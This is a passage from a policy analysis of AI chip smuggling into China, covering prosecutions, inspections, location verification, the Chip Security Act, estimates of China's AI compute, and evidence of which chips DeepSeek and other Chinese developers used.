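Two smaller cases became public between the Megaspeed reporting and the listing. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese charges of August 2026 were worth about $40 million and would contain around 600 chips at eight per server. In Texas, federal investigators broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company on shipments worth $160 million, according to GZERO Media. The Justice Department said the exports took place between October 2024 and May 2025. When it announced the case in December 2025, Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

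The $160 million includes exports the ring attempted but did not complete. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China. At $25,000 each, the price implied by similar cases on Epoch AI's list, they would be worth about $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million.

The table gives the delay in each case. It also includes the rack of Blackwell chips found in Shanghai and an alleged scheme, described by the Justice Department, to send servers to China through Thailand.

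| Case | When the chips moved | When the public learned | Delay | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024–2025; $510m in April–May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 months for the $510m; up to 26 months for the first sales | One guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges; Chang a fugitive when charged |
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2023 to 2025; any diversion undated | Press in late 2025; officials in November 2026 | Up to two years or more for the early imports | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List |
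| Texas | October 2024–May 2025 | December 2025 | 7–14 months | Guilty pleas from Hao Global and its owner |
| Taiwan | No public date | August 2026 | Unknown | Charged |
| Thai route | Alleged conspiracy began in May 2023 | By March 2026 | Up to 34 months from the first planning | Charged |
| Rack in Shanghai | Late 2025 | November 2026 | About a year | No charge announced |

By comparison, Nvidia publishes its accounts about a month after each quarter ends, so a lawful sale becomes public within one to four months. An official setting policy for 2026 could learn from the Supermicro indictment what smugglers did in the spring of 2025. But the government can know well before the public does. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed for at least a year before the press reports of late 2025, and the court kept Sun's plea sealed for a time.

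The cases are also a poor sample of chip smuggling. The Justice Department has brought only about six chip-smuggling cases in the United States, according to GZERO Media. American prosecutors need a link to American law or territory, and the Supermicro case has several: an American manufacturer, servers assembled in the United States and payments through New York banks. A server that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer and then to Shanghai gives American investigators fewer such links to pursue. The mix of cases may therefore reflect where investigators can get evidence more than how smugglers usually operate.

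The evidence is weakest on what happened to the servers in China. The Justice Department's summary of the Supermicro case names no Chinese buyer, and prosecutors can prove a conspiracy to export the servers without showing how anyone used them. ServerNews cites earlier reports that four Chinese universities with military ties had acquired restricted Supermicro servers, but no public evidence connects those servers to Company-1. A prosecution can show the number and type of chips in one scheme better than any market survey, but it usually reveals little about whether the chips trained a language model or were used by a military laboratory.

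### Who inspects the servers?

BIS can check a buyer before it grants a licence, or visit afterwards to see whether the goods are still there. Export control officers posted at American embassies do much of this work, with help from visiting agents and embassy staff. In recent years BIS has had about a dozen of these officers and has made on the order of a thousand checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts. For a time, a single officer covered all of South-East Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

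Company-1 did receive a visit, which Commerce arranged for December 2025, seven months after the $510 million of shipments. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared by setting out non-working replicas of the servers with matching labels. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The defendants had also allegedly staged thousands of replicas for Supermicro's own auditors, including for an audit in August 2025. The Justice Department doesn't say whether the replicas fooled the Commerce inspectors.

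If inspectors accept a replica as real, the check is worse than no check, because the file then wrongly confirms that the server is in Malaysia. The alleged deceptions worked, where they did, because the people under inspection knew about the visits in advance and had time to prepare. The inspectors also relied on boxes, labels and serial numbers, which don't show that a machine works, and some of the people who arranged the inspections were allegedly part of the scheme. Prosecutors say that Chang found a "friendly" auditor and that Company-1 produced false leases to suggest it had enough data-centre space for its purchases. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports an allegation that one auditor was enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense when he should have been inspecting servers.

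Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to say how and where they will use them, and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, whose job is to sell the servers. One reported order worth $120 million was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in the order as smuggled.

At congressional hearings in early December, Huang told senators that smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia has very little visibility past its direct buyers. His admission that smuggling occurs was a change from his position in May 2025. The hearings added little information about quantities.

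The House committees had questioned Huang in private on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Representative Brian Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games. Mast was one of the questioners and was unhappy with the answers, and the public cannot check his description because the committees have not released transcripts.

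### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report, which cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice.

A tracker can show a shipment's route and final address as the shipment moves, while court cases reveal them only afterwards. But trackers don't show where untracked shipments go. Because officials choose shipments they already suspect, the share of tracked shipments that reach China would greatly overstate the share of all shipments that do. Officials could estimate the total amount of smuggling by tracking shipments chosen at random, but most of the trackers would go to honest buyers.

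### How a signal can show where a chip is

Location verification checks which country a chip is operating in. The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

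Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay adds at most 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, and even the southern Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true limit is closer to 1,000 kilometres.

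The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its reply but can't make the signal arrive sooner, so it is hard to make the chip seem closer than it is. A satellite-positioning receiver is more precise but easier to deceive, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS thought companies could soon provide a software-only version of the timing method at a fairly low cost.

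The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds might come from Shanghai or from a congested network in Johor. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, or it might be switched off, broken or disconnected. Officials would have to investigate each possibility. The check also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip was elsewhere.

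The fullest recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that timed signals, backed by physical inspections, would be affordable, generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also think the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times, and having a certified third party run the landmark servers.

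Such a register might improve knowledge of the total more than the signals would. It would list every covered chip and its permitted location, and officials could count the chips that failed to reply. That count would be an upper limit on smuggling of covered chips, because some of the missing chips would be broken or idle. Prosecutions can't provide an upper limit, because nobody knows how many schemes remain undiscovered.

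Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents an H200 in Johor over a network, the chip is still at its registered location.

### What Nvidia offers

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang first appeared before the House committees, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight*. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 chips. The company has also claimed tens of millions of chips in service in approved countries, so the software has so far reached about half a percent of them at most.

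World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the customer installs a small program on each server to collect basic information about the chips and send it to a cloud platform that Nvidia runs. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, says the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Both may be right if Nvidia stores the data but leaves the customer to produce a report, in which case officials would depend on the customer's cooperation.

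This requirement would help most with companies that are honest but badly organised. A smuggler can leave the program off the servers he sends to China. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed what it will do to customers who refuse to use it. Even so, the requirement would make a dispute like the one over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips easier to resolve, because a cloud company that had imported 136,000 chips and could verify only 86,000 would have to explain the rest to an auditor.

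Nvidia also promised to keep checking customer sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### The fight over a legal requirement

The industry resisted a legal mandate for more than a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes it harder to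 argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that a customer chooses to run is easier to build than a check that works even when the owner tries to defeat it.

Nvidia also objected on security grounds, arguing publicly in August 2025 that building remote controls into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This objection applies much more to a switch that can disable a chip than to a timed reply, but Chinese officials had already treated the two as related. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged hidden access in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden access. A tracking requirement could reduce Chinese companies' lawful chip purchases, which are the ones the US government can count most accurately.

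Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

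The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose timed signals, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic on-site audits would also qualify. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound because inspections on a known schedule leave time to move or replace the servers, which prosecutors say happened at Company-1.

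The Act would also require chipmakers to report credible evidence of diversion to the government (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Under an earlier version, companies would have kept the location data and contacted officials only when they had evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cited this to reassure people worried about surveillance. If the final law works the same way, BIS will receive reports about suspicious chips but not the full list of locations it would need to estimate how many chips are missing.

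## How uncertain is China's total, and can other methods narrow it?

Adding up the four channels gives a total for China's AI compute, but the figures that go into it differ greatly in quality.

### Adding up the channels

Known smuggling cases involve nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates China had bought legally or made domestically by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100e gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. Smuggled chips would make up 19 percent of the low total and 57 percent of the high one. The range for the total is calculated here from Epoch AI's figures and was not published by Epoch AI.

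The true range is wider, because the sum treats the 1.2 million as exact and leaves out compute rented abroad. The 1.2 million probably also omits some Chinese chips, because Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but not from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. ChinaTalk estimates that those smaller makers had sold about 204,000 H100e. Including them raises the total to between 1.7 and 3 million and lowers the smuggled share to between 17 and 53 percent. The ownership data available in May 2026 ended with the last quarter of 2025, so the sum could not be brought up to date.

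ChinaTalk's own total includes renting. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its ranges.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90 percent range | High end divided by low end | Share of the total range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 | 6% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 | 18% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 | 38% |
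| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 | 39% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 | |

Smuggling and renting account for more than three-quarters of the uncertainty in China's total. A perfect count of lawful imports would narrow the range by only 6 percent, so better records of licensed sales can't make the estimate much more precise.

The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding up the low ends of the four estimates and, separately, the high ends. That is too wide for a 90 percent range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. Errors in the two least certain channels may even offset each other. Each chip that Megaspeed bought to rent to Chinese companies is either in a foreign data centre or in China, so putting it in the wrong channel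 doesn't change the total, though counting it in both makes the total too high.

There is little reason to count rented chips at less than their full speed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. That seems too pessimistic, because the chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer can deliver the training data beforehand, as the engineers with the suitcases did.

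ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports a later and much higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, which put China's total across all channels at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. About 1 million of the 2026 figure is rented, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's estimate. The other 3.6 million is about twice what ChinaTalk counted inside China. Some of that difference is real growth, since Huawei alone expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, but the two totals come from different analysts, so the difference between them doesn't measure a year's growth. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute. The share is 52 percent based on ChinaTalk's medians.

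### Working backwards from demand

The day after ChinaTalk published its count of chips, it published an estimate by Nick Corvino based on how Chinese companies use their compute. Corvino had not seen the total from the chip count, and he also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest part is business use, which he put at 40 percent of the American level. He was least confident about the 45,000 H100e he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial uses. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55 percent of the time, which raised the estimate to 431,000. He then added 128,000 for training, which gave about 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment, which put China's total at 2.8 million. At 10 percent the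 total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million.

The last step seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already includes chips that are waiting for requests and training clusters that stand idle eight months a year. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the compute actually running by 20 percent. That compute is 237,000 for users plus an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million H100e, or 0.9 to 2.7 million across his range. His 2.8 million is right only if four-fifths of China's chips are not in service at all, which is hard to believe when Chinese companies are paying smugglers for more. The match between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore weak evidence for either. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

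A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what one H100 does on 16-bit numbers. If the officials were counting 16-bit operations, as Chinese totals often do, their total is about 1.6 million H100e, near the bottom of the range from Epoch AI's figures for chips inside China. If it includes smuggled chips, it suggests that smuggling was well below Epoch AI's median. But the officials may have had no way to count those chips, and they may have included data centres that had not yet opened.

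### Listing the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers built it using company announcements, automated searches and two analysts who read Chinese. China had 15 percent of the computing power in the dataset and the United States about 75 percent.

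The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power. For China, Pilz and colleagues' yearly totals were between 10 percent (in 2023) and 20 percent (in 2024) of those from the market research firm IDC. Measured in chips, their coverage of China is much lower. Their analysis includes about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold there, and none of the roughly one million H20s. They found 8,000 of the 310,000 Hopper chips that press reports attributed to ByteDance, and could not confirm any of Tencent's 230,000.

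Coverage of computing power is better than coverage of chips because Chinese announcements often give a system's speed without naming its chips. Many also omit whether the speed is for 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, which can change the figure severalfold. Some give one figure for several sites, or only the number of server racks.

Scaling this dataset up into a national total would be circular. The estimate that it covers 10 to 20 percent comes from dividing by IDC's figure of about 725,000 H100e for the end of 2024, so scaling up would only return that figure. If IDC missed smuggled chips, the true coverage is lower than estimated.

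Pilz and colleagues didn't publish their method for finding Chinese systems or any details that would identify the systems. They wanted to protect their sources, because operators had previously censored Chinese websites that foreign reports cited, or replaced them with malware. Researchers can ask for the method, but ordinary readers can't check the Chinese entries. The same risk to sources keeps some of what outsiders know about Chinese compute from becoming public.

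They blame some of the secrecy on American policy, mainly the sanctions on named organisations rather than the chip controls. Announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to additions to the Entity List, and they think this is probably why China began to release less. They say only that the chip controls "may have incentivized" more secrecy, especially among owners of smuggled chips. They also report that the secrecy had little effect on their own work. They found fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 but more again in 2024, and the systems they found never made up less than 10 percent of IDC's total. This is mildly reassuring, but they did most of their searching in 2024 and 2025, when some of the older announcements could already have disappeared. That would lower their coverage of the early years and hide a later decline in openness.

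### Buildings, electricity and money

Satellites can photograph a data centre regardless of how its owner got the chips. Analysts can then estimate the site's power supply from its cooling equipment and substations, and work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI keeps a public map of large AI data centres that relies partly on such images, but its *AI Chip Owners* says the map still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues note that SemiAnalysis has a commercial database of data centres, which the public can't analyse. The US government could buy access to that database, and it has its own satellites.

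Even when a site's power is known exactly, an estimate of its compute can be far off. Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's rated power by 2.03 to account for the rest of the server and network, and by another 1.1 for cooling and electrical losses. An H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.6 kilowatts by this method, so a 100-megawatt site could hold 64,000 of them. The H20 is rated at 400 watts, so the same site could hold 112,000 H20s, but they would equal only about 17,000 H100e. An analyst who can't tell which chips are inside could be wrong by a factor of almost four. The site may also be half empty or full of ordinary servers. Pilz and colleagues' power estimates closely matched the figures owners reported, but they calculated power from known chips, which is much easier than working out the chips from the power.

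Company spending can include smuggled chips that trade records miss, because the buyer still has to pay for them. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would invest about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for the five largest American cloud companies. The Chinese total includes buildings and ordinary servers, but it covers only four companies and probably leaves out most rented compute, which companies usually record as a running cost.

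Suppose $50 billion of this spending goes to AI hardware. The Wall Street Journal put the cost of the Blackwell chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia at more than $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 per H100e. At that price, $50 billion buys 1.6 million H100e. H20s cost about $150,000 per H100e once servers and networking are included, so the same money would buy only about 330,000. Knowing the chip type still leaves a wide margin of error, since Pilz and colleagues think their own cost estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Spending data is therefore more useful for detecting sudden changes than for estimating China's total compute.

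Loan documents can be far more precise. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai was discovered because a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Business Standard's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the lender's filings with Chinese regulators gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in the manufacturer's public warranty database. A second company had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Lenders want a record of what they can seize, and owning the chips doesn't break Chinese law. These filings give a chip's type, owner and location together, which almost no other public source does. But they cover only equipment that someone has borrowed against, and Beijing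 could restrict access to them as it did with procurement notices.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek publishes more about its hardware than most developers, and outsiders have studied it more than any other Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Outsiders can check the claim because DeepSeek also published the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per active parameter (a number in the model used to process that token). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H800 runs at 35 percent of its top 16-bit speed, that takes about 2.6 million hours of chip time, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Corvino multiplied DeepSeek's figure by 1.5 because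 he thought Chinese companies understate their compute. If he were right about this run, the chips would have run at about 22 percent of top speed, which would be poor for a company known for efficient engineering.

The hardware for one training run doesn't show how many chips a company has. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated 50,000 chips, but thought 10,000 were H800s, 10,000 were H100s and the rest were mostly H20s. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, its estimate equals about 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's. Pilz and colleagues thought DeepSeek probably owned 30,000 H20s, but left them out of their analysis because they weren't sure the chips were in one place. No public source has settled the number. Which chips DeepSeek has also matters legally, because it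 could have bought the H800s and H20s lawfully but not the H100s.

Congressional investigators later obtained records from Nvidia, and in January 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the records attributed DeepSeek's results to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. They support DeepSeek's account, given about 13 months earlier, of which chip it used. They also suggest that Nvidia learned much more from selling chips lawfully than its invoices recorded, because its engineers knew how a leading Chinese developer trained its models, something Washington learned only when Congress asked.

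### The Blackwell allegation

By late 2025 there were reports that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that "smuggling seems far-fetched" but that it pursued every tip (ICT Business, *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*). On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells (The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew.

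DeepSeek released its V4 models in April. The first public technical evidence about the chips used to train them came on 12 November, when Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published an analysis of the models. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers, which a chip generates by dividing the work among its processor cores. The pattern of these numbers depends on how many cores the chip has, and training doesn't completely erase it. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the versions in its largest racks have 152. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and core layouts for one that reproduced the traces left in each model.

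Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found that both V4 models and four models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. The search was so large that chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the noise, but the six matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The models are public, so anyone with the skill can repeat the test.

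This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells when it began training V4. The test identifies only the chips that generated the starting numbers, but few developers would have a reason to switch chips after that. It doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time. The test also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it can't settle the older dispute about whether DeepSeek used banned Hoppers.

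The public therefore had good evidence of the chip type about seven months after the model's release and nearly nine months after the official's statement. In early December, that statement was still the only public evidence for the location in Inner Mongolia.

The number of chips is much less certain. Unemployment Labs estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for the larger V4 model, with a range of 750 to 6,000. It used the same sort of calculation as for V3, but had to assume how efficiently and for how long the chips ran. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in these numbers. Even at the top of every range, the five models they gave estimates for would together have needed about 27,000 chips, or some 60,000 H100e. That is about 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total, so studying models can show which chips a developer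 has used but can hardly narrow the national figure.

The method may not last either. It works only on models that developers publish in full, and a developer who knows about it could generate the starting numbers on a different processor.

### What have US officials said?

The February statement was unusual because an official described the chips, the developer and the likely location before outsiders could check any of it. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made another accusation. He said that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, and had used more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that he cited American intelligence. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely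 unfounded.

The analysis of the models later supported both officials on the type of chip. It matched Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the GB200 or GB300, the family Kratsios had named. This is some of the best public evidence that the government can learn things other observers can't, at least about a few prominent developers. The evidence is not conclusive, because the press had reported on DeepSeek's Blackwells before the official mentioned them, and the government may have relied on some of the same sources.

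The official in February said that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, but said only that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia. Neither accusation was an estimate of how much compute China has. The government did estimate a whole channel when Kessler gave a figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, but outside analysts soon arrived at four times as many. An agency can learn from a single informant or intercepted message that one developer has a certain rack of chips, but it can't get a national total that way.

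## Did the controls cause the loss of visibility?

The effect of the controls is the difference between what the United States knows now about China's AI compute and what it would know if Nvidia had kept selling freely to China. A comparison with 2021 would blame the controls for everything that has changed since. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), about ten times the figure for the whole of fiscal 2022. Chinese chips have improved, AI developers have become more secretive, and Beijing has limited foreigners' access to Chinese records.

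"Selling freely" could mean either of two policies. Under the first, the United States would never have restricted AI chips, so Chinese companies could have bought Blackwells as American companies do, and few would have had a reason to smuggle. Under the second, it would have banned the best chips but allowed sales of weaker ones such as the H20, as it did until April 2025. Only the second policy has been even roughly tested.

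### The H20 episode

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, from the chip's introduction in 2024 to April 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts sales for 2024 at $12 billion to $15 billion. The two figures are consistent, since Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were rushing to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

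On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20s to China. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world, and any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it by slightly altering the H20. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) said that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

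The Financial Times then reported that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of restricted chips into China in the three months after the April rule. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the report (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

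In July the United States said it would license the H20 after all. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. But Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings says Nvidia sold none after the reversal. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered.

This looks like strong support for the visibility argument. The United States stopped a trade that analysts could measure to within about 10 percent, while smugglers sold chips that analysts could count only from press reports. The reported smuggling was worth an eighth of the $8 billion in sales that Nvidia expected to lose over nearly the same three months, but the smuggled chips had about half the computing power of the lost H20s. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, $8 billion would have bought 530,000 to 670,000 H20s, or 79,000 to 99,000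 H100e.

But the smuggled chips were B200s, H100s and H200s, which the United States banned throughout, rather than H20s. Smugglers were also only just starting to get Blackwell chips, since the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s, which are Blackwells, from April. Smuggling would probably have grown that spring even if Nvidia had kept selling H20s.

Another American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, may explain some of the rush. The Supermicro defendants were allegedly hurrying to get ahead of it as early as January, three months before the H20 restriction. Some of their servers may be part of the $1 billion the Financial Times reported.

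The reported $1 billion does not even show whether smuggling rose. In Epoch AI's model, about a third of 2024's smuggling, or some 52,000 H100e, took place in the last quarter, when any Chinese company could buy H20s. That is more than the 44,000 H100e reported for the spring. But this compares a modelled total with a reported minimum, so smuggling may well have risen. If the reporters found only a quarter of the trade, the true amount was about 176,000 H100e, roughly twice the computing power of the lost H20s.

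The apparent fall in demand in July is better evidence that the H20 restriction had encouraged smuggling. Washington had not legalised Blackwells, but buyers had new reason to expect that they could buy other chips lawfully. The fall suggests that some buyers will accept a weaker lawful chip instead of a better smuggled one. But Epoch AI does not estimate the size of the fall, and Beijing intervened before it was clear whether it would last.

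Nobody has traced what the other H20 customers did. Some had probably stocked up and could wait, while others may have bought from Huawei or rented computing power abroad.

The restriction also destroyed less knowledge than the value of the sales suggests, because BIS had no list of H20 users to lose.

### What else made China's compute harder to count?

Several other causes have little to do with chip controls, or began before them.

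| Cause | When it began | Was it a response to American policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive for self-sufficiency in chips | 2014 | Not at first, but the cut-off of Huawei in 2019 and the 2022 controls strengthened it |
| State laboratories keep machines off the Top500 | Second half of 2020 | Probably to the Entity List |
| Limits on giving data to foreigners | Data Security Law in September 2021; procurement records by spring 2023 | Partly, to foreign research and sanctions |
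| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | Summer 2025 | Partly, to the changes in H20 policy |
| Commercial secrecy | Before 2022, in many countries | Mostly not |

Asia Society rightly argues that the controls did not create Beijing's interest in self-sufficiency. But the same article says that the controls forced Chinese AI companies to turn to "inferior hardware or foreign rental", and counts this as a success. So a defender of the controls accepts a central claim of the visibility argument, that the controls moved demand into channels that are harder to observe. Beijing was paying for chip factories long before 2022, but the controls brought those factories many of their AI chip customers.

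China's limits on buying Nvidia chips are harder to assign to one side. In November 2025, a few months after the guidance on the H20, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Brookings suggests four reasons for keeping American chips out:

- Officials put a strong domestic chip industry ahead of the short-term needs of AI developers.
- They expect Washington to change the rules again, as it did with the H20.
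- They think Chinese companies can manage without American chips.
- They care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best models.

Beijing might eventually have limited Nvidia's sales even if Washington never had, because China has protected domestic industries before. Brookings compares chips with payment cards, where China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market in the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, grew. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly says that Beijing would rather have companies buy Chinese chips even if they lag behind, so the American ban had been "achieving exactly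 what China wanted."

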